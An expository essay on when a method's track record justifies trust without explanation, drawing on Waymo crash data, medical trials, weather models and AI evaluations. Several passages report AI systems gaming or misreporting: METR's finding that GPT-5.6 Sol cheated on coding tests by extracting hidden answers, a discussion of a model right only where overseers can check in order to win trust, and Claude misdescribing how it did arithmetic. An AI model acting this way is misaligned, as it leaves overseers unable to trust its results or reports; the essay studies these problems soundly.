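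A more important criticism concerns what people know before the driving starts. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an engineers' mailing-list discussion, argues that nobody would build such a car without extensive precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to earlier confidence. Suppose the car's design and closed-track tests lead engineers to think it is 90% likely to be half as deadly as human drivers and 10% likely to be twice as deadly. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 98% confident in the safer figure. Someone who started at 50% should reach only 84% after the same miles. The engineers' higher confidence is warranted only if the design and track tests gave them good reason to start at 90%.

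All these calculations also assume that nothing relevant changes. If engineers revise the software halfway through, the earlier miles count only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one.

### What Waymo's record can settle

Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, Waymo, now has a record large enough to test some claims about safety. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed analysis, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It compares Waymo's crashes with benchmarks based on human drivers' mileage and police-recorded crashes. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

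The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, has since made an independent comparison. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes of the kind people would report to police. At the human rate, they would have had about 200. Luck might move a count of 64 down to about 50 or up to about 80, so it cannot explain the difference.

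The crash count is a bigger source of doubt. IIHS had to estimate which crashes a human driver would have reported, and judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars qualified. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if IIHS had wrongly excluded about 136 of Waymo's driverless crashes.

The results are also less certain for individual cities. Streetsblog (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, perhaps because of inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin. The study's data ended in 2024, and even a year later Austin accounted for only 10.7 million of Waymo's 170.7 million reported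 driverless miles. A passenger in Austin therefore has much weaker evidence of Waymo's safety than one in Phoenix.

Deaths are even harder to judge from a driving record. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 54% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone, so even a perfect record would be almost no evidence that the fleet was less deadly. According to EVwire, Waymo claimed more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, or about 3 where the company would have expected 48 from human drivers. But that distance is still less than the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires to draw a conclusion about deaths, even if none occur.

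Waymo's cars have so few serious crashes that it is reasonable to infer they also cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. This assumes that the serious crashes they still have are not much deadlier than those of human drivers. To check this, someone would need to study the crashes as well as count them.

### The best of a thousand rules

A record is also misleading when people choose it from many because it looks good. Suppose someone tests 1,000 worthless rules for predicting coin flips on 100 flips each. Any one rule has a 2.8% chance of getting 60 or more right, so about 28 will. The best will probably score around 66. If the tester publishes only that rule and its score, readers may think the score is very unlikely to be luck.

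If someone chose a single rule in advance, 59 correct answers out of 100 would be fairly good evidence for it, since a worthless rule scores that well less than 5% of the time. If someone tried 1,000 rules, the passing score would have to be 70 to keep the chance that any worthless rule passes below 5%. Readers who see only the winning rule and its score cannot tell which standard to apply, because they don't know how many rules its inventor tried.

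A fresh test removes the illusion. The 28 apparently successful rules will average 50 on another 100 flips, because their first scores gave them no advantage. Suppose now that the flips are not quite random, and that one rule among the 1,000 really can predict 70% of them. If the tester keeps only rules that score at least 60 each time, she should expect the following:

| Tests passed | Worthless rules left, on average | Chance that the good rule is left | Good rules as a share of those left |
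|---|---|---|---|
| One | 28 | 99% | 3% |
| Two | 0.8 | 98% | 55% |
| Three | 0.02 | 96% | 98% |

The tester does not need to know why the good rule works, but she needs new flips each time, because scoring the rules again on the old ones would give the same result. New flips also stop being a fresh test if developers keep adjusting a rule until it passes on them.

Machine learning always has this problem, because training tries many settings of a model's numbers and keeps those that score well. A high score on the training cases is therefore weak evidence, but the same score on cases not used in training or selection can be strong evidence. The azithromycin trial was a fresh test in this sense, because earlier studies had only suggested a benefit and the trial tested for it in new communities.

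### Right wherever anyone can check

Even a large and fresh record fits more than one general claim. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". Suppose an object is grue if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for an emerald first dug up in 2031.

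Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject the word, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need a date to define "green". He thought "green" was the better word for predictions because people had long used it to make them. Others prefer a world in which colours do not depend on when people look. Both replies may be right, but neither is based on observing more emeralds.

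The same problem arises for a method whose results people can check only in some cases. In March 2019 Paul Christiano and Wei Dai discussed it in connection with the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. As Zhu (2019) recounts in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, often through flashes of insight that he could not explain, and mathematicians have since proved nearly all his claims. Zhu asked whether people reasoning in explicit steps could match an AI system that found theorems in this way. (The "HCH" of the title is an imaginary arrangement in which people answer questions by consulting one another.)

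Christiano accepted that people may use such an intuition "because it works" when they can check what it suggests. They take on a further obligation when it also suggests things they cannot check. Even then, he argued, its record might justify believing the unchecked suggestions if "this process gives true answers" was more plausible to begin with than "this process gives true answers only where I can check".

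Probabilities make the point clearer. Suppose someone gives "right everywhere" a probability of 0.3 before seeing any results, and "right only where I can check" a probability of 0.2. The remaining 0.5 belongs to hypotheses on which the process would make mistakes that she could detect. She checks many answers and finds them all correct. If this refutes the other hypotheses, only 0.3 and 0.2 remain, and she divides each by their sum:

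- right everywhere: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6
- right only where I can check: 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4

Both hypotheses have doubled in probability, to 0.6 and 0.4, so the first is still one and a half times as probable as the second. Another million successful checks would not change these probabilities, because every success was certain under either hypothesis.

Wei Dai objected that the unwelcome hypothesis could end up with a probability of almost 50%, which seemed unsafe to him, especially in a training scheme that relied on many such judgements. Christiano asked where the 50% came from. He also argued that being right only in the checked cases would probably not be catastrophic in itself, but would become so if the process was pursuing a goal of its own and gave true answers to win people's trust.

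Dai's concern about repetition is sound even if 50% is too pessimistic. If a system relies on 100 separate processes, each with an independent 99% chance of being right in every case, the chance that all of them are is only 37%. Christiano's reply matters too, because the harm depends on what happens in the unchecked cases. A mathematician could reasonably spend a month trying to prove a conjecture with a 60% chance of being true, but an engineer could not reasonably rely on it to design a bridge.

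If we suspect that a heuristic is right only about the answers we can check, learning to check new kinds of answers helps test that suspicion, but checking more of the same kind does not. When Ramanujan died in 1920, mathematicians could have suspected that he was right only about claims they knew how to prove. Later mathematicians proved many more of his claims, so that suspicion was false. One could still suspect that he was wrong about the claims nobody will ever prove, but this is much less plausible, since it is hard to see how his intuition could have depended on the abilities of mathematicians not yet born.

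A random sample avoids the problem if the sampler could have checked any case. If a radiologist rechecks a random tenth of a program's diagnoses, and the program cannot tell which ones she will choose, she has no reason to fear that it is right only in that tenth. But she would have reason to worry if she could check only the patients who later had surgery.

How the process developed also affects the prior probability of each hypothesis. Ramanujan's intuition had no obvious reason to fail exactly where proof was difficult. But when a model learns from an overseer's reward, a tendency to be right and a tendency to satisfy the overseer receive the same reward whenever the overseer judges correctly. Training doesn't favor the first, so we should take more seriously the hypothesis that the model is right only where the overseer can check.

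### When a success should not count

Counting successes assumes that people can recognise them. This assumption caused problems when METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

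GPT-5.6 Sol often obtained its score by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The same set of attempts gives very different results depending on how METR scores the cheating:

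| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts at cheating removes all the data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. Counting them as failures is reasonable if the aim is to measure how often the model does what its users ask, but it may underestimate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task properly. The result also depends on METR catching the cheating, because any it missed would count as success.

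METR has to know something about how the model reached its answer to apply its usual rule, because a program that compares the answer with the expected one cannot distinguish a solution from a copy. The problem is that the test measured the wrong outcome. METR wanted to know whether the model could write working software, and it measured whether the submission passed. This does not show that outcomes are never enough without an explanation. If the testers could put the hidden tests completely out of the model's reach, passing them would again be good evidence, whatever method the model had used. Until then, they need to examine how the model obtained its successes to know what those successes show, which requires much less than explaining why its methods work.

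### Checking every answer

Sometimes people don't need to judge the method, because they can check each answer before they use it. Mathematics offers the clearest example. A formal proof states its assumptions in an exact language, and every later line must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a computer can check it. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter how it was found, just as it doesn't matter whether someone guessed the factors of a large number if multiplying them gives that number.

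People don't have to be able to follow the whole proof, either. According to *Intuition and Observation*, a formal proof of almost any interesting conjecture would be incomprehensible to people, yet mathematicians widely agree that such a proof establishes the conjecture. The paper mentions the proofs of the Four Colour Theorem (four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match) and the Kepler Conjecture (about the densest way to stack spheres). Both proofs seem to need computers because the work takes more time, patience and accuracy than people have.

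People still need to check the program that verifies the proof and the translation of the conjecture into the exact language. The program could contain a mistake, so it helps if it is short enough for people to inspect, or if several independent programs agree. The translation is overlooked more often. If someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" to include 1, the computer may accept a valid proof of a different claim. Someone must read the definitions and the final statement, even if nobody reads the thousands of lines between them.

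People who accept only answers checked in this way need not worry that the method may be right only where they can check it, but they also gain nothing from it where no check exists. Zhu draws a similar distinction about Ramanujan. Reasoning in explicit steps seems adequate to verify his results, but Zhu doubts that it could reproduce the intuitions that led him to them.

Few practical decisions allow such a check. Before a car turns left, nobody can prove that the turn will end safely, and a doctor often cannot confirm a diagnosis until after treatment. In such cases, people must judge the method by its record in other cases and by what they know about how those cases compare with the present one.

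## What a causal explanation adds

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that hospitals should not insist on AI systems that people can explain. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter, but London thinks medicine's theories of disease are patchy and often turn out to be false. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease returning, until trials showed the theory was wrong.

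London concludes that when a careful test shows that something works, that finding is often better supported than any theory of why it works. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system that its doctors can follow over a more accurate opaque one, some patients will get worse diagnoses, and the explanation they get in return may be false. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote London's description of a blanket preference for simpler models as "a lethal prejudice". London would still restrict each opaque system to the tasks on which it has been tested.

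Hatherley and colleagues object that accurate diagnoses do not guarantee healthier patients. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand, or respond badly to what it tells them. This is a good reason to run trials that measure how patients fare when doctors use a system, as well as the system's accuracy. But London recommends such trials himself, and a trial could also reveal whether doctors do better with a simpler system they understand.

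### A plausible mechanism and 63 deaths

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra heartbeats, so they seemed likely to prevent these deaths. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors prescribed drugs of this class for that purpose without verified evidence that they reduced sudden death.

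The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the idea. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how 2,309 patients first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine. The investigators kept only the 1,727 whose extra heartbeats a drug had suppressed, and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo, so every patient in the comparison had already responded as the theory required. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking the corresponding placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

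The theory was correct but incomplete. Extra heartbeats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them, but nobody had shown that suppressing them would prevent deaths or that the drugs had no other important effects. A complete causal account would have included whatever killed the patients, but doctors could not tell from their partial account that anything was missing. When the trial ended, the investigators were right to stop giving the drugs, even though they still did not know how the drugs had caused the additional deaths.

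Results can also mislead people who apply them too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending CAST's warning to patients with other heart conditions, who were not included in the trial. The CAST investigators had said in 1989 that they did not know whether the results applied to other patients.

### An opaque system in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested an opaque AI system in much the way London recommends. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In MASAI, according to Lund University, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score and marked anything suspicious. One radiologist then read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software as a neural network. Its marks show radiologists where to look, but not how it arrived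 at the score.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without the software. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. Finding more cancers doesn't prove a benefit, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The investigators therefore also counted "interval" cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These better indicate whether the software misses dangerous cancers.

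*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with the software and 1.76 without it (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This result met the criterion set in advance for accepting the software, which was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, but it did not show that the software reduced interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

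These figures count cancers rather than deaths, and they come from radiologists working with version 1.7 of the software, so they do not show how it would perform alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers. It is probably an improvement, but a hospital that installs it will send different women's mammograms to a second radiologist, and MASAI did not test that.

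Within these limits, MASAI supports London. Health authorities can have good reason to use the software without knowing how it recognises a tumour.

### Whether a trial is enough to establish a cause

Some philosophers would say that a trial like CAST or MASAI provides only half of the evidence a causal claim needs. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in medicine requires evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence that a mechanism connects them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation can be due to a confounder or chance, but this is less likely if a known mechanism links the two things. A real mechanism may have no overall benefit because another mechanism works against it, as in CAST.

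Critics point to treatments that people should have accepted before anyone knew the mechanism. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate among the mothers fell from 11.4% in 1846 to 1.3% in 1848. Semmelweis thought doctors were carrying particles from corpses to their patients, which was roughly right, but without a theory of germs he could not explain how the particles caused disease. Many doctors rejected his conclusion, partly because it didn't fit their own theories. Defenders of the thesis can say it describes how medicine worked at the time, but if it is about what people *ought* to require, it seems to excuse doctors who let mothers die while they waited for an explanation.

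Its defenders reply that people need evidence that some mechanism exists, but need not know what it is. The philosopher Phyllis Illari distinguishes between what evidence is about and how people obtain it. Laboratory work can provide evidence of a mechanism, but so can a trial. If azithromycin lowered child mortality across hundreds of randomly chosen communities, something must have connected the drug to the children's survival.

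This reply saves the thesis by making it much less demanding. If a good enough trial can provide both kinds of evidence, nobody needs a causal explanation to establish that a treatment works. Mechanisms remain useful when trials are small or biased, and when people want to go beyond what the trials tested, as the World Health Organization did when it advised giving azithromycin only to infants.

### When asthma seemed to protect people

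In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that one model consisted of readable rules, one of which gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk of dying.

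Pneumonia patients with asthma did have a lower risk than other pneumonia patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Without hospital treatment, they would have been in much greater danger.

The following invented figures show how such a model can predict deaths correctly and still be dangerous. Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 patients with pneumonia:

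| Patients | Usual treatment | Deaths under usual treatment | Deaths if sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with asthma | Intensive care | 50 (5%) | 250 (25%) |
| 4,000 others, mildly ill | Ordinary ward | 80 (2%) | 80 (2%) |
| 5,000 others, severely ill | Ordinary ward | 900 (18%) | 1,500 (30%) |

A model that learns from these patients' records will correctly predict risks of 5%, 2% and 18%. If the hospital tests it on a random sample of other patients under usual treatment, its predictions will be correct again. Suppose the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%. The mildly ill do just as well at home, but 250 of the patients with asthma die instead of 50. Total deaths rise from 1,030 to 1,230.

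The model predicted what happens to patients with asthma, but the hospital needed to know what would happen if it sent them home. Statisticians write the first as P(death | asthma), the probability of death among patients who have asthma, and the second as P(death | asthma, do(home)), where "do" marks an intervention. In this example the first is 5% and the second is 25%. Using the model causes a distribution shift, because it changes the treatment that made the model's predictions accurate.

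In *The risks of risk assessment*, Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) describe another case in which someone could make the same mistake. A model from New Zealand predicts that one woman who takes medicine for high blood pressure has an 11% risk of heart disease or stroke within five years. If someone changes her entry to say she doesn't take it, the predicted risk falls to 8%. That drop is not a good reason for her to stop taking the medicine. People take it because they have had high blood pressure, which raises their risk, and the model has no record of their earlier blood pressure.

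### Could a trial have caught it?

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. In 86% of comparisons between a patient who died and one who survived, the best network assigned the higher risk to the patient who died. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, did so in 77%. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, they knew how to correct the asthma problem but feared that the networks had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk.

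In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) calls the readable rules the key to discovering the problem. But discovering it also required knowing that doctors sent patients with asthma to intensive care, which is a fact about hospitals rather than about the model. A researcher who had asked at the start how doctors had treated the patients in the data could have predicted the problem without seeing any rule.

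A trial would have revealed it too. If the hospital in the example randomly assigned half of its 10,000 patients to the new policy and half to usual treatment, it should expect about 615 deaths under the new policy and 515 under usual treatment, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Van Geloven and colleagues agree that data from randomised trials can support predictions about treatment without any other causal reasoning, but they warn that most trials are too small and too selective for this.

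The trial would therefore have been enough to reject the policy, but about 100 patients would have died because of the policy. The trial could also have missed a danger to a smaller group. If only 50 of the patients were pregnant, and going home tripled their risk from 4% to 12%, we would expect three deaths among the 25 women under the new policy and one among the other 25, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If the policy helped other patients, its average result might even look good.

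Watching the model's accuracy after the hospital adopts it is less reliable than a trial. In the asthma example, accuracy would collapse and staff would notice, though only after patients had died. But *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model can harm patients and still predict well. Suppose a model gives frail patients an 80% chance of dying, so doctors stop offering them intensive care, and 90% die. The model then looks good at picking out the patients most likely to die, although its use caused some of the deaths. The paper also shows that if a model's predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model is useless for decisions, because using it has not changed the outcomes.

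Explaining the pattern did not by itself supply the right prediction. Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term from the model or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) makes a similar edit, giving patients with asthma an average risk, and calls it conservative because their true risk may be higher. In the invented example, an average risk would be about 10%, which is high enough to keep them in hospital but less than half of the 25% they would face at home. The data cannot show their true risk without intensive treatment, because hardly any of them went without it.

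*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) criticises patching the asthma term. In its view, the basic error was using a model for a question it had not been trained to answer. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes the right question as who would be most likely to die if everyone received the same care. Caruana appears to agree that the fault depends on the use. In slides, Caruana (2022) says that the unedited model is right for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

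London draws the same lesson from this case. He thinks the remedy is to test the model on the decision it will guide, rather than to prefer models that people can read. The case supports that rule, but the researchers needed causal knowledge before the test to see that predicting deaths and choosing whom to send home were different tasks.

### X-rays from the wrong hospitals

A model can also fail because it is applied to data from a new place, even if nobody acts on its predictions. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks to recognise the disease from chest X-rays and reported excellent results. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined such networks in 2021. Most of the X-rays of infected patients had come from different sources than the X-rays of other people, so a network could score well by learning to recognise the source.

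DeGrave and colleagues trained networks that did almost perfectly on test X-rays from the same sources as the training images, and much worse on X-rays from elsewhere. When they looked for the parts of the images that affected the predictions, they found that the networks often relied on printed text, such as the marker for left or right, and on how the patient was positioned. People who train models call such features "shortcuts".

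A causal explanation distinguishes a shortcut from a real sign of disease. COVID-19 produces cloudy patches in the lungs, so these should appear in infected patients at any hospital, although other diseases can cause them too. The virus does not affect the lettering that a hospital prints on its X-rays. The lettering is correlated with the disease only because of how researchers collected the images, so there is no reason to expect the same correlation at a hospital that contributed none of them.

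The networks failed when DeGrave and colleagues tried them on images from elsewhere, so ordinary testing was arguably enough in this case. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that a network might use a shortcut and still pass such a test. Suppose two hospitals both use a portable machine for their sickest patients. A network that recognises the portable machine would do well at both, but fail at a third hospital that uses it for everyone. Only a test at the third hospital would reveal the problem, and someone unaware of the shortcut would have no reason to test there. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use such systems until someone has explained what the systems rely on. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that knowing what a network relies on can show which tests would be most informative.

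### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather forecasting is the most favorable case for judging a model by its results. Traditional forecasting programs use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. Learned models instead find patterns in decades of past weather. Their forecasts can soon be checked, and the problem with the asthma model does not arise because forecasting a storm doesn't change its path.

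Learned models have done very well under these conditions. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its model GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produced that leading forecast, put its own learned model into regular service in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. The Centre said the learned model outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. Learned models still depend on physics, because their starting estimate of current conditions comes partly from a physics-based program.

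But the most important forecasts may concern storms unlike any in the record. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether FourCastNet, a learned model, could forecast such storms. They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without tropical cyclones in categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale. They then used each version to forecast category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

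Both versions were about equally accurate on the world's weather overall, but the one trained without strong cyclones consistently underestimated the category 5 storms. A forecaster who looked only at overall accuracy would have had no warning of this error, because such storms are a tiny part of the weather.

The researchers also trained versions of FourCastNet on data that left out strong cyclones from only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions had some success in forecasting category 5 storms in that region. FourCastNet could therefore apply some of what it learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another, but it could not extrapolate from weaker cyclones to strong ones.

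Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same weakness, since most learn in similar ways, but they tested only FourCastNet. Physics gives forecasters a reason to believe that an unprecedented storm is possible and a way to calculate how it might develop. Physics-based forecasts can still be wrong, because their programs simplify clouds and other small-scale processes, and people adjust these simplifications to match past weather. A forecaster could reasonably rely on a learned model on most days and pay more attention to a physics-based one when conditions approach record extremes.

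### What success under every shift requires

The people using a method may need causal knowledge to judge where it will work. A mathematical result partly answers the separate question of whether the method itself must contain such knowledge. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent (a person or program that makes decisions to achieve a goal) must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it does well under a large enough range of distribution shifts.

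By a causal model they mean a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. They measure how well the agent does by its *regret*, which is how much worse its average result is than the best possible one:

δ = (average result of the best policy) − (average result of the agent's policy)

If the agent's regret is zero under every shift, someone who knows what it would decide in each case can work out the exact causal model, at least for the variables that affect the agent's results. If its regret is never more than δ, they can work out an approximate model. When δ is small, the error in each probability is at most proportional to δ, although weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with a good approximate causal model can use it to find decisions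 with low regret.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent makes a decision that does not itself change the conditions that determine how well it turns out. Diagnosing a disease fits this, but treating it does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so that no single decision policy is best everywhere.
- The agent does well whichever variable someone changes, and also when chance determines which of several changes occurs.
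- The agent knows what the change is. This makes its task easier, so an agent that does well without being told must have learned at least as much.

The result also excludes rare coincidences, such as a cause that affects how variable the outcome is but never its average.

The driver who takes a back road to work illustrates how the proof derives a causal model from a set of decisions. Suppose a jam on the main road has a probability of 0.8 when the school is open and 0.6 when it is closed. She wants to take the back road if there will be a jam and the main road if there won't, and both mistakes are equally bad. She should therefore take the back road whenever a jam is more likely than not. On ordinary days that is true whether or not the school is open, so watching her on those days would reveal nothing about how the school affects traffic.

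Now suppose someone tells her that the school will open with probability *p*, and that otherwise the police will keep the main road clear. The chance of a jam is 0.8*p*, so she should switch to the back road once *p* exceeds 0.625. If *p* is instead the probability that the school will be closed, and the police will again keep the road clear otherwise, the chance is 0.6*p*, and she should switch at about 0.83. An observer who knows only where she switches can divide 0.5 by each figure and learn that opening the school raises the chance of a jam from 0.6 to 0.8.

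She may be unable to state either probability, and may even deny that the school makes any difference. The theorem requires only that her decisions across all the possible changes contain the information, whether she has it as beliefs, a feeling about each situation or an enormous list of what to do. Richens and Everitt therefore call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. They do not claim that the agent reasons with such a model or that people could easily extract it, though they hope future methods will make extraction practical.

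Their own example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. If she can judge the patients' risks well without first observing what happens to them, and could do the same after any other change, she must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI system with the same ability would need the same knowledge. The pneumonia networks evidently lacked it, since they would have kept predicting lower risk for patients with asthma after those patients stopped receiving intensive care.

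Richens and Everitt's theorem does not cover some skills. The ball-catching method works for balls of any speed, and would work under any strength of gravity, because the catcher reacts to the changing angle of the ball rather than calculating its path. Nobody could work out the strength of gravity from the catcher's rule. This does not contradict the theorem, because the catcher's movements help determine whether the catch succeeds, and the same rule is best whatever the strength of gravity. The example shows that a robust method need not contain a model of everything that affects its success.

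Later work extends the idea to agents whose actions change their environment. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), the main result of *General agents contain world models* (2025) is that if an agent can achieve every goal that requires up to *n* steps of planning, its choices reveal how its environment works with an error of order 1/√*n*. The error therefore roughly halves when an agent can plan four times as far. The 2025 result assumed that the agent could see everything relevant, and the 2026 paper extends it to agents that cannot, and to less capable agents.

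Under these theorems, a good record is not enough to infer that a system has a causal model, because they assume success under every change in a large set and a record usually covers only a few. FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones, for example, had an excellent record on ordinary weather. The reverse inference is more useful. Under the assumptions of Richens and Everitt, if an agent's decisions do not reflect some important causal relationship, there must be a shift under which it does badly. A network that diagnoses COVID-19 from the lettering on X-rays will therefore fail at some possible hospital, but that is a reason not to use it only if such a hospital exists and might install it.

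## What a stated reason adds

A radiologist looks at an X-ray and says that the patient has pneumonia, because there is a cloudy patch at the base of the left lung. Her reason lets a colleague look at the patch and object that it is only the edge of the heart. A student can learn to check the same place on the next patient's X-ray, and the patient can mention that an illness left a scar there ten years ago. If she had said only "pneumonia", they could have asked how often she is right but would have had nothing else to examine.

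For these purposes, it doesn't matter whether the patch made her think of pneumonia. She may have made up her mind when she saw how ill the patient looked, and noticed the patch afterwards. The patch is still evidence, and her colleagues can judge how strong it is. A stated reason can be a good argument for a conclusion even if it isn't what led the person to it. But someone who wants to predict her future diagnoses, or find out why she makes mistakes, needs to know what she actually relies on.

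### Four identical pairs of stockings

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often misreport what influenced them. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but the share of shoppers who chose each one rose from left to right: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers cited qualities such as the knit or the weave. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected them.

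In another study, students memorised pairs of words and later answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across several similar questions, learning the related words raised the share of such answers from 10% to 20%. The students rarely mentioned the words when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

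Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the reasons for their choices from common beliefs about what influences such choices, rather than by observing their own minds. Their evidence was that outsiders who only heard about an experiment tended to guess the same reasons that participants gave. On this view, people's reports are correct when the common belief happens to be correct.

Nisbett and Wilson's studies support a narrower conclusion than readers sometimes draw, because their evidence is strongest for quick judgements that people explain later. The effect of position shows up only across many shoppers, so no shopper could have noticed it in her own choice. In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested that shoppers might have looked from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. If so, a shopper who said she chose the last pair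 because it seemed better would have been right, even though position helped determine which pair came last. People also describe their thinking more accurately during a task than afterwards. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon showed that what people say while working through a puzzle usually fits the steps they take.

### How a language model explains its arithmetic

Language models can also give false accounts of how they reached an answer. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum, and another worked out that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

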